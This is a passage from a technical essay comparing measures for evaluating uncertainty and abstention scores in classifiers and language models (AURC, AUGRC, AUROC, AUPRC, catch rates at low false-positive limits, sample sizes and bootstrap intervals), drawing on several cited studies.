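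| Flexible errors | It accepts error measures other than right or wrong | AUROC |

AURC fails the second requirement in an example with 20 predictions. Two scores have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has a better AURC. A third has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first, but still a better AURC, because the first makes one very confident error. Traub and colleagues find that subtracting the best achievable AURC, or rescaling it, does not fix this. Another area, based on the F1 score, gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%, even with a perfect ranking.

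AUGRC is their replacement. When answers are simply right or wrong, it depends only on AUROC and base accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × π(1 − π) + ½(1 − π)².

The AUGRC is 0.173 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.122 for Score A and 0.235 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.136 for Score B. The first term is the amount added by misordered pairs, and the second is the AUGRC of a perfect score. The total is half the chance that, of two random answers, both are wrong or a wrong one ranks ahead of a correct one.

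When several scores apply to the same answers, base accuracy is constant, so under the formula AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC adds information only when the methods also change which answers are correct.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Some of the scores require a different way of training or running the classifier, which also affects its accuracy. They resampled each test set 500 times and ranked the scores by AURC and by AUGRC. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Significance tests showed that the rankings were stable under each measure, so sampling noise does not explain the difference.

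AURC and AUGRC rank two methods in opposite orders on the CIFAR-10 images. DG-Res trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses that option as its score. MCD-PE runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the entropy of the averaged prediction. DG-Res had higher accuracy and its score ranked predictions better, yet by AURC it came eighth, behind MCD-PE in fifth. By AUGRC, DG-Res came third and MCD-PE seventh.

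A few confident errors caused this. DG-Res made 446 errors in total, of which four produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, all within the most confident 27% of predictions. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an error in first place adds about 0.001 to AURC. All 446 errors together would add only about that much if the score ranked them last. (The most confident errors were mostly images with ambiguous or wrong labels, which makes the weight on them harder to defend.)

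Other evidence suggests that the leading methods often stay the same when the measure changes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares uncertainty scores for language models, averaging their ranks across AUROC, AUPRC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and ranking them separately by AURC. When the models answer directly, the same four methods reach the top tier in both rankings. Four methods also do so when the models reason first. But the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus AURC, so the comparison partly compares AURC with itself. The agreement is also about which methods reach the top tier, whereas Traub and colleagues report changes in exact rank.

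### Whether weight at the top is a flaw

For a system that must almost never give a wrong answer, extra weight on confident errors sounds like an advantage. McDermott and colleagues defend it for that purpose. Their advice depends on what the evaluator knows about use:

- For comparing models without a particular use in mind, they recommend AUROC, because there is no reason to value one repair over another.
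- If missing a positive is the costlier mistake, as in early cancer screening, they again recommend AUROC, since the mistakes that matter have low scores.
- If several groups must share a scarce resource fairly, they recommend AUROC even though the top of the list matters most.
- If false positives are much more costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, they recommend AUPRC. Their example is choosing candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

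McDermott et al. and Traub et al. largely agree on general benchmarks. An abstaining system with a high penalty for wrong answers falls under the last item, where a measure that weights all misordered pairs equally would hide the most important errors.

The weights in AUPRC and AURC come from dividing by coverage and are unrelated to how harmful an error is. At a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Score B yields 204 points and Score A yields none, yet their AUPRCs differ by less than 0.01 and Score A has the better AURC.

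Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant. Stopping at 24.4% coverage, where the predictions accepted under Score B first include four errors, gives a partial AUGRC of 0.0031 for Score A and 0.0005 for Score B. This reverses the ranking, with Score A's area about six times Score B's. The range of thresholds matters far more here than the choice between selective and generalized risk.

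### The class-imbalance claim

A common rule is that AUPRC is better than AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason. If there are very many negatives, many false positives can still amount to a low FPR, so AUROC may look deceptively good. *VAE-Inf* (2026) makes the same argument and credits a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier. Gupta and Buscaldi chose AUPRC as their main measure because AUROC "can be overly optimistic under imbalance".

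McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with the help of a language model, for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better way to compare models under class imbalance. They found 424 papers that make it. Of these, 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequent citation, with 144 mentions, is Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance but never make the claim about the area under it, which averages over thresholds.

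McDermott and colleagues also object that a high AUROC is a problem only for someone reading the number on its own. A measure used to choose between two methods needs to reward the right improvements. Theorem 1 supports this. Base accuracy enters AUPRC as a constant multiplier and through coverage, but AUPRC differs from AUROC in giving extra weight to the top of the ranking, whether or not the classes are balanced.

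The worked example allows a direct test. Keep both ROC curves as they are and change only the mix of correct and wrong answers. AUROC stays at 0.827 for Score A and 0.765 for Score B. AUPRC becomes:

| Base accuracy | Correct positive: A | Correct positive: B | Wrong positive: A | Wrong positive: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.483 | 0.974 | 0.953 |
| 60% | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.760 | 0.603 |
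| 90% | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.391 | 0.203 |

When correct answers are rare and count as positive, Score B's strength at low FPR clearly raises its AUPRC, so the rule is partly true in this case.

A strong model has the opposite imbalance, with 90% of its answers correct. If correct answers are the positive class, precision is at least 90% nearly everywhere for both scores, and AUPRC is slightly higher for Score A. Following the rule would instead make the rare class, here the wrong answers, positive. Score A's AUPRC is then almost twice Score B's, although Score B still gives eight times as many correct answers at an FPR of 1%. The classes are equally unbalanced in the first and last rows, so imbalance alone cannot determine which area to use.

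*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a trade-off in which AUROC favours neither class but does not reflect how many errors occur, while AUPRC emphasizes the positive class. For abstention, the usefulness of AUPRC therefore depends on which class is treated as positive and whether the system will use the part of the ranked list that this choice emphasizes.

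### Comparing models with different accuracy

Comparing scores across models is harder than comparing two scores on the same 1,000 answers, because each model gets different questions wrong. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out that each model therefore creates its own classification problem, and they conclude that AUROC and AUPRC are not comparable across models. They make an exception for detecting inputs from outside the training domain, where the labels are usually the same for every model.

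*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which trains probes to detect wrong tool calls, by contrast calls AUROC reliable for comparing models with different error rates because it is invariant to class imbalance. But this invariance holds only if the scores within each class, correct and wrong answers, keep the same distribution when the number of answers in each class changes. A more accurate model usually changes which errors remain, so those distributions may change too.

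Suppose the model in the worked example learns the answers to the 200 wrongly answered questions with the highest uncertainty under Score A, and its new answers have the same spread of scores as its other correct ones. Base accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. At every threshold, the system now gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones, so it is better for any user. But AUROC falls from 0.827 to 0.679 because the errors that were easiest to detect are gone. AUPRC rises from 0.852 to 0.887, and AUGRC improves from 0.122 to 0.071. Someone who looked only at AUROC would think the system had become worse at abstaining.

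AUPRC has the added problem of a moving chance level. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that, with errors positive, it can rise either because detection has improved or because the model makes more mistakes. The benchmark by Lawal and colleagues contains a striking case. Hallucination rates ranged from 44.1% to 76.5% across its five models:

| Model and detector | Hallucination rate | AUROC | AUPRC (errors positive) | AUPRC / rate |
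|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 76.5% | 50.1% | 77.1% | 1.01 |
| MedGemma-4B, ReXTrust | 76.5% | 93.0% | 97.2% | 1.27 |
| Lingshu-32B, maximum entropy | 44.1% | 74.7% | 62.0% | 1.41 |

The first detector, which checks whether sampled answers contradict each other, does no better than guessing on MedGemma-4B. Its AUPRC there is still 15 points higher than that of a moderately good detector on Lingshu-32B. Lawal and colleagues therefore compare AUPRC only within a model, and use AUROC as their main measure.

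*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AUPRC by the error rate, which gives every random detector a value of one. The highest possible value is one divided by the error rate, so it differs between models: 1.31 for MedGemma-4B and 2.27 for Lingshu-32B. ReXTrust, a probe that separates MedGemma-4B's errors very well, therefore gets a lower normalized value than maximum entropy does on Lingshu-32B, as would even a perfect detector for MedGemma-4B.

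AUGRC avoids some of this. It measures how often a system gives a wrong answer, averaged over all levels of coverage, so it compares whole systems fairly when they are tested on the same questions. But it mixes accuracy with ranking, so a system can have a better AUGRC without having a better uncertainty score.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, give a clear example. They tested models that answer questions about images, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and used the probability of the final answer as one of the scores. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

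| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC (lower is better) | Prediction-rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.143 | 0.432 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.104 | 0.011 |

AUGRC improves down the table even though the ranking gets worse, and the last version ranks answers about as well as chance. AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking quality. Between the first two rows, the AUROC implied by its formula falls from about 0.67 to 0.61. If AUROC had not fallen, the gain in accuracy would have lowered AUGRC to 0.113, so the worse ranking cancelled nearly half of the improvement.

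Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to the reasoning text, which reaches a conclusion before the model states its answer and so makes that answer look probable whether or not it is right. To test this, they masked every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same final answer, on 3,900 questions from another dataset. The prediction-rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, compared with 0.210 when they masked the same number of random tokens. Because the answers were identical in all three conditions, accuracy could not have caused the change. Comparisons between models seldom allow such control, but reporting accuracy next to the area at least lets readers see which of the two has changed.

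### Mixed groups of questions

The same problem arises within a single test set that mixes easy and hard questions. In Theorem 3, McDermott and colleagues consider two groups with different shares of positives and a score that is well calibrated for the group with the smaller share. As that share approaches zero, the single repair to the ranking that would raise AUPRC most almost certainly lies in the other group. This is because the top of the list, where repairs have the largest effect, contains few members of the group with rare positives.

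They tested this on artificial data in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. At each step of one experiment, they made 15 slightly shuffled versions of the ranked list and kept the one with the best overall AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Choosing by AUPRC improved it for the group with more positives and made it worse for the other. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives, but the bias towards the group with more positives grew as the difference in shares increased.

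When correct answers are the positive class, AUPRC favours the group with higher base accuracy. A developer who tuned a score for AUPRC on a mixture of easy trivia and hard medical questions could therefore improve the order of the trivia answers without moving the confident medical errors. If wrong answers are the positive class instead, the bias is towards the group with more errors.

Mixing tasks can also affect AUROC. Ye and colleagues note that, unlike accuracy, the AUROC of a mixture is not the average of the AUROCs of its parts. It also depends on comparisons between correct answers from one task and wrong answers from another. In their function-calling tests, the average uncertainty per token had an AUROC of 0.76 on requests that needed a single call and 0.72 on requests that needed several, but 0.71 on the two together, lower than on either alone.

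Mixing tasks can also give a score a higher AUROC than it has on either task alone. Ye and colleagues included answer length as a deliberately naive baseline. Its AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.49 on the same two tasks but 0.59 on the mixture, presumably because the tasks differ in difficulty and length helps to tell which task a request came from. These differences are about the size of the standard errors for a single model, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. Ye and colleagues recommend testing on the mixture because a system that applies one threshold to all requests has to handle the tasks together.

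## What comparisons at strict limits have found

The ROC curves of Score A and Score B cross by design. Few studies have tested at a strict threshold whether the curves of real scores cross in the same way. The most thorough one limits how many good texts a detector may flag, which tests the opposite end of the curve from a limit on how many wrong answers are accepted. Others set a loose limit on risk or count only the first answers withheld.

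### Reasoning before a verdict

In a study first released in October 2025, Chegini and colleagues tested whether detectors work better on two tasks when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In safety detection, a model labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether a source text supports an answer to a question. The study covered five ordinary language models, three reasoning models and three models fine-tuned as detectors. Each model either wrote out its reasoning first or gave the label at once. In both modes, the score was the probability the model gave to the label "unsafe" or "fail".

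The positive class in this study is the bad text, unsafe or hallucinated. To keep the two conventions apart, call the share of bad texts flagged the *catch rate*, and a good text flagged a *false alarm*. The main measure is then the catch rate when at most 1% of good texts set off a false alarm. Chegini and colleagues report these averages for a fine-tuned safety classifier and two hallucination detectors:

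| Detector | Reasoning first | Accuracy | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned (safety) | Yes | 80.6% | 0.855 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 46.0% |
| | No | 76.9% | 0.884 | 40.0% | 54.8% | 62.6% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned (hallucination) | Yes | 83.0% | 0.876 | 35.4% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| | No | 71.9% | 0.843 | 46.5% | 53.8% | 59.0% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model (hallucination) | Yes | 85.8% | 0.921 | 39.2% | 62.0% | 69.1% |
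| | No | 81.4% | 0.889 | 51.8% | 61.6% | 65.6% |

Reasoning raises accuracy in all three cases but lowers the catch rate at the 1% false-positive limit. For the two hallucination detectors, reasoning gives the higher catch rate at the 5% limit, so each detector's curves with and without reasoning cross.

The pattern at 1% is consistent. Across both tasks there are 19 comparisons between the modes, and the average catch rate was higher without reasoning in every one, although accuracy was higher with reasoning in 16. (The FinanceBench AUROC and catch rates for the larger Lynx-70B repeat those of Lynx-8B exactly, so that model's averages may be slightly off.)

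The size of the loss varies widely. The fine-tuned Llama model's drop from 40.0% to 13.8% is the largest for safety. Before fine-tuning, the same model caught 29.5% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.8% without, so most of the gap appeared after training. The three reasoning models had large gaps without this fine-tuning. QwQ-32B, for instance, caught 8.1% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 31.7% without.

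A reader could have seen the problem in the safety results from AUROC, which was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models and almost tied for the other two. AUROC would not have revealed the problem with hallucinations, because it was higher with reasoning for seven of ten models. The study's best-known figures, 40.0% and 13.8%, are therefore a case where accuracy was misleading but AUROC pointed in the right direction.

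### Results by dataset and the CovidQA exception

The averages weight each dataset by its size, which hides large differences. These are QwQ-32B's catch rates on the six hallucination datasets, where "combined" means the plain average of the scores from the two modes:

| Dataset | 1% false alarms: reasoning | Direct | Combined | 15% false alarms: reasoning | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 45.9% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
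| PubMedQA | 23.6% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| RAGTruth | 10.6% | 14.4% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| DROP | 6.4% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 47.6% | 21.8% |
| FinanceBench | 15.8% | 10.2% | 18.0% | 92.0% | 29.6% |
| CovidQA | 70.6% | 26.6% | 79.2% | 96.6% | 86.2% |

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the catch rate at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to reasoning producing few false alarms there. At its default threshold, QwQ-32B flagged 2.4% of faithful answers after reasoning, so the threshold needed little tightening to reach 1%. Lynx-8B, by comparison, flagged 17.3% of faithful answers by default across the six datasets.

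Reasoning also helped on CovidQA for the other two reasoning models and the two larger Qwen2.5 models, but it hurt the other five models, including both Lynx detectors.

When each dataset counts equally, reasoning makes almost no difference to the average catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate. QwQ-32B catches 28.8% with reasoning and 29.7% without, and the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 catches 30.2% with reasoning and 30.0% without. The clear deficit with reasoning in the published averages for these two models therefore comes mostly from HaluEval, by far the largest dataset, and may not apply to questions like those in the smaller datasets.

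For QwQ-32B, combining the two scores worked better than either mode alone on all six datasets, with a weighted average of 58.0%. The combination was less reliable elsewhere, beating the direct verdict on the safety datasets for only three of the five ordinary models. It also requires running the model in both modes.

### Why reasoning lowers the catch rate

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised confidence. After reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier gives most texts a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 of being unsafe, including many it gets wrong. Without reasoning, more of its errors fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They tracked this shift by cutting the reasoning off after each token and measuring the probability at that point. For a harmless request for a 60-second video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" started at 9% and reached 99%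 after scams and get-rich-quick schemes came up in the reasoning. The average probability across false alarms rose in the same way.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores lower it only if reasoning moves some good texts above bad ones. At a 1% limit, a few such texts are enough, because the highest-scoring 1% of good texts set the threshold. The traces also cover only false alarms, which by definition end with a high probability of "unsafe", so some rise was to be expected. A comparison with correctly flagged texts would show whether reasoning raises the scores of good texts more than those of bad ones.

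Changing the prompt recovered part of the loss. Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its catch rate after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts. Asking Llama-3-8B to list arguments on both sides helped less, raising its catch rate on another safety set from 15.9% to about 21%. That was still below the 44.0% it reached when giving a direct verdict, so one-sided reasoning explains at most part of the loss.

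### What the 1% limit means for abstention

The safety results apply only by analogy, since an unsafe prompt is not a wrong answer, but a hallucination detector's score can serve as an uncertainty score if the system withholds the answers it flags. With correct answers as the positive class, limiting false alarms to 1% means keeping the TPR at or above 99%. At that threshold, QwQ-32B's FPR, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 60.8% after reasoning and 48.2% without. Both are far from the low-FPR region, so they provide little evidence of how well the score works when few wrong answers may be accepted.

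At the loosest limit in the study, 15% false alarms, TPR is at least 85%. QwQ-32B's average FPR is then 15.2% with reasoning and 22.6% without. Reasoning now gives the lower FPR, as it does for at least seven of the ten hallucination detectors at this limit. On FinanceBench, QwQ-32B's FPR is 8.0% with reasoning and 70.4% without. PubMedQA is the only one of the six datasets where QwQ-32B still does better without reasoning, with an FPR of 6.6% against 10.4%.

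A reader who took "reasoning hurts at low false-positive rates" as advice for strict abstention could therefore choose the worse mode. The evidence doesn't support the opposite advice either, because none of the averages comes near an FPR of 1% and the curves could cross again before that point. On CovidQA alone, some detectors come near 1%, but the better mode depends on the detector. At a TPR of at least 85%, K2-Think, another reasoning model, lets through 1.8% of hallucinated answers with reasoning and 8.8% without, while Lynx-70B lets through about 1.3% with reasoning and none without.

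### Stated confidence at a strict limit

Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100, and compared this number with the probability of the label token on nine safety datasets. The average catch rates at 1% false alarms were:

| Score | Direct verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

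At the strict limit, stated confidence identified no positives on five of the nine datasets when the model answered directly, and none on four when it reasoned first. Yet it ranked the texts much as the other score did, with average rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.81. Scores that agree closely over a whole list can therefore still perform very differently at one end of it. This is probably because stated confidence takes few distinct values, so many texts tie and no threshold can separate them.

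Token probability had a much larger advantage over stated confidence when the model gave its verdict directly than when it reasoned first. After reasoning, their averages were nearly equal, and stated confidence did better on three datasets. On one of these, OpenAI's moderation set, it caught 29.0% of the unsafe texts, compared with 6.7% for token probability. On average, reasoning improved the results for stated confidence and worsened them for token probability, though this was for only one model and one task.

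Seifi and colleagues tested 12 open models that answer questions about images. Of the stated confidences that their program could read, 80.7% were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. The strictest threshold that lets any answer through would therefore let through about four fifths of them. If 61% of the answers were correct, which is the average accuracy in the study, that group would include at least half of all the wrong answers. Such a score can reach a low FPR only by withholding every answer or picking among the tied answers at random.

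P(True), which reads the model's judgement from a token probability, did much better than stated confidence. Averaged over all benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.71, against 0.60 for stated confidence, and it let the system answer 45% of questions at 20% risk, against 28%. In both studies, reading a probability worked better than asking the model for a number.

### Function calls and the first answers withheld

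In their function-calling study, Ye and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test set, and marked each call by comparing its structure with a reference. The scores included the negative log-probability of the whole call and semantic entropy over ten sampled calls, grouped by structure so that argument order made no difference. A third score used only the probabilities of tokens that carry meaning, such as function names and argument values, excluding required punctuation.

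On the four answerable task types together, the averages were:

| Score | AUROC | Normalized AURC (lower is better) | PRR, first 30% withheld | PRR, first 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Probability of meaningful tokens | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

(Normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.)

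The probability of the whole function call has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, but semantic entropy has a higher prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) over the first 30% of answers withheld. Semantic entropy also has the higher PRR on each of the eight groupings of answerable requests. It loses this lead on the two groupings that include requests no available function can satisfy.

According to Ye and colleagues, AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, including regions where no deployed system operates, while the truncated PRR depends only on the most uncertain answers, where a deployed system would abstain. Their claim about where deployed systems operate holds for a system that may withhold only a few calls, but it is harder to accept for the irreversible errors they warn about.

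In the paper's results for the hardest task type, withholding the 30% of calls with the least probable meaningful tokens raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 calls, the system then makes 70, including about 10 of the original 21 wrong ones, so its FPR is still about 47%. The truncated PRR doesn't measure performance on the calls that would remain under a strict limit.

Normalized AURC gives those calls more weight, and by this measure semantic entropy does much worse, at 0.52 against 0.37. The reason may be that repeated samples of a function call tend to be the same, since the average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary questions. In one example, a model added an argument that did not belong, and every sample had the same meaning as the wrong call. Semantic entropy is then zero, so the error ranks among the most certain answers. The whole-call probability can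 still be slightly lower because of the one bad token.

The reversal between AUROC and PRR is small, and the evidence for it is limited. Across the eight models, the AUROC difference between the two uncertainty scores was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31), and Ye and colleagues did not test the PRR differences.

### Coverage limits and fixed thresholds

Seifi and colleagues judged 12 uncertainty scores in three ways on the same answers: by AUROC, by coverage at 20% risk, and by how often the system rightly gives or withholds an answer at a threshold chosen beforehand. They chose that threshold on a sample of up to 60 questions from each benchmark and then applied it unchanged to all of them. The best score depended on the length of the answers and, for longer ones, on the measure:

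| Answers | Best AUROC | Best coverage at 20% risk | Most correct decisions at the fixed threshold | Correct decisions if the system answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Kernel language entropy, 0.76 | Kernel language entropy, 51% | Kernel language entropy, 73.4% | 62.0% |
| One sentence | P(True), 0.72 | P(True), 65% | Replying "UNKNOWN", 76.0% | 68.7% |
| Long | Kernel language entropy, 0.74 | P(True), 36% | VL-Uncertainty, 68.9% | 55.6% |

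Kernel language entropy resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity between sampled answers instead of sorting them into separate groups. VL-Uncertainty groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but first alters the image and the question. The last column follows from the definition of the measure, because a system that never withholds an answer makes the right decision exactly when its answer is right.

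The differences for long answers are small enough to be due to chance, while the result for sentence-length answers is clearer. Letting the model reply "UNKNOWN" gave the most correct decisions but only 34% coverage at 20% risk, about half the coverage of P(True). An "UNKNOWN" reply is a yes-or-no score, so if more than 20% of the remaining answers are wrong, the only stricter setting is to withhold every answer. P(True) offers many thresholds, some of which meet the limit.

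At the fixed threshold, a score can also do worse than answering every question, even when its AUROC is well above chance. On sentence-length answers, kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.68, but only 63.7% of its decisions were correct, compared with 68.7% for answering everything. The same was true of nine of the 12 scores. Their rankings were informative, but that information was lost because the threshold was shared with other kinds of question.

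Seifi and colleagues built a router that uses token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones, then added a rule that treats an answer as uncertain if the model replies "UNKNOWN" when asked again. The rule raised average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79, but coverage at 20% risk stayed at 48%, presumably because the errors it caught were already being withheld at that limit.

At the best coverage for each answer length, the system would still give roughly 27% of all wrong short answers, 42% of wrong sentence-length answers and 16% of wrong long answers. Even with this loose limit, Seifi and colleagues conclude that no score reaches the coverage needed for safe deployment. The best scores achieved 52% to 76% of the coverage that a perfect ranking would allow with the same models.

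### High AUROC with few correct answers

Coverage depends heavily on the model as well as the score. Among the 12 models, average AUROC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75, while coverage at 20% risk ranged from 20% to 61%. Accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%, and the more accurate models could answer more questions within the risk limit even when their uncertainty scores ranked answers no better.

In the rare-disease study by Jiang and colleagues, an extreme case, AUROC reached about 0.90, higher than any average in the image study, but there was no usable operating point. At most 4.6% of the systems' first diagnoses were correct, so at a precision target of 90%, coverage could be at most about 5%. To keep half of the correct diagnoses at that precision, a score would need an FPR of 0.27% or less. An AUROC of 0.90 is compatible with an FPR many times higher at that true-positive rate.

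Jiang and colleagues' result shows that even a good ranking may be of no use to a system whose model is usually wrong. The same AUROC would help a lot if the model were right 60% of the time, so the result isn't a reversal between two scores.

### Changes of measure and changes of task

When two studies, or two averages, rank methods differently, the cause may be the measure or the questions. The cleanest way to tell which is to keep the texts and their labels fixed and change only the measure. Ye and colleagues' comparison does this by applying all the scores to the same calls, and the image study does it within each answer length.

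Chegini and colleagues also judge the same texts in both modes, but their averages are harder to interpret because they combine six datasets on which reasoning has very different effects. The following table shows the change with reasoning on each dataset, where a positive number means that reasoning helped.

| Dataset | QwQ-32B: AUROC | QwQ-32B: catch rate at 1% | Lynx-8B: AUROC | Lynx-8B: catch rate at 1% |
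|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | −0.008 | −20.3 points | +0.0005 | −12.1 points |
| PubMedQA | −0.020 | −30.4 | +0.093 | −7.4 |
| RAGTruth | +0.033 | −3.8 | −0.032 | −23.8 |
| DROP | +0.251 | −0.6 | +0.308 | −1.0 |
| FinanceBench | +0.245 | +5.6 | +0.103 | −2.8 |
| CovidQA | +0.049 | +44.0 | +0.004 | −11.4 |

For QwQ-32B, AUROC and the catch rate are higher in the same mode on four of the six datasets. Their averages are higher in different modes because large AUROC gains on DROP and FinanceBench outweigh small AUROC losses on HaluEval and PubMedQA, where the catch rate fell steeply. Much of this conflict therefore comes from differences between tasks. For Lynx-8B, the two measures are higher in different modes on five of the six datasets. On PubMedQA, reasoning raised its AUROC from 0.795 to 0.888 but lowered its catch rate from 28.0% to 20.6% on the same answers, so the curves for the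 two modes cross.

Agnimo and colleagues instead kept the measure the same and varied the task and model. They ranked their 46 scores by AUROC on each of 12 combinations of four tasks and three models (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2). The tasks were staying faithful to a source text (RAGTruth), giving short factual answers, writing long factual answers, and declining questions about things that do not exist. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of scores that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

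With the model fixed, average agreement between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% to 57% of pairs kept their order, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. With the task fixed, agreement between models was higher but uneven:

| Task | Kendall's τ between models | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 86% |
| Short factual answers | 0.66 | 83% |
| Faithfulness to a source | 0.34 | 67% |
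| Declining false premises | 0.30 | 65% |

Changing the task can thus reorder the methods almost completely, even when the measure stays the same. The lowest ranks varied less than the highest. Mahalanobis distance, which scores how unusual the model's internal state is compared with a training set, ranked in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations.

In the image study, the ranking of the scores also depended on the model. The average AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while the average for kernel language entropy barely changed. On Qwen3-VL-32B, P(True) reached 0.75 and kernel language entropy 0.68, whereas kernel language entropy was higher on most smaller models.

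Agnimo and colleagues' results for RAGTruth show how a feature of the task can determine which score performs best. For Llama-2-13B, response length, which they had included only as a baseline, had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of every uncertainty score. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, so it would be nearly useless as a score on a task where all answers are about equally long.

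## Small samples, tied scores and thresholds fixed in advance

A curve measured on a test set only estimates how a score will perform on new questions, and the estimate is least reliable at the left edge. The model in the worked example gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, so an FPR of 1% means that only four wrong answers are accepted.

### Sample sizes at a low FPR

If a threshold fixed in advance lets through 4 of 400 wrong answers, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its FPR runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If the true FPR were 0.27%, four or more wrong answers would get through only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 2.54%, four or fewer would get through equally rarely. The interval tends to be wider than necessary. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) finds that a nominal 95% interval of this kind contains the true rate 97.7% of the time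 on average.

The same interval applies when the evaluator reads TPR at 1% FPR off a curve, which means placing the threshold just after the fourth wrong answer. FPRs from 0.27% to 2.54% correspond to TPRs from 11% to 43% on Score B's curve and from 1% to 14% on Score A's. Score B's eightfold lead at an FPR of exactly 1% is therefore much less certain than it looks on the two curves.

A threshold that lets no wrong answers through in a test can still have an FPR above zero. If the true FPR is *b*, the chance that none of *n* wrong answers gets through is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *b* ≈ 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). If a test contains 400 wrong answers and the threshold withholds them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the FPR is below about 0.75%. To show with the same confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, the threshold would have to withhold every wrong answer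 in a test with about 3,000 of them.

Telling an FPR of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 2,600 wrong answers. About 26 of them would be accepted at 1%, and about 13 at 0.5%. A count of 16 or fewer would rule out 1% at the usual significance level, and a score with an FPR of 0.5% would produce such a count about five times in six. More accurate models have to answer more questions to produce 2,600 wrong answers, from 6,500 at 60% base accuracy to 26,000 at 90%.

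When two scores rank the same answers, the number of wrong answers needed to compare their FPRs also depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose one score has an FPR of 1% and the other 0.5%, at thresholds fixed beforehand. If every wrong answer that gets past the better score also gets past the worse one, about 1,600 wrong answers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If no wrong answer gets past both, it takes about 4,700.

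### Bootstrap intervals

Evaluators usually put an interval on TPR at a fixed FPR with the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the old one:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Find the threshold that lets through 1% of the wrong answers in this new sample.
3. Record the TPR at that threshold.
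4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recorded values.

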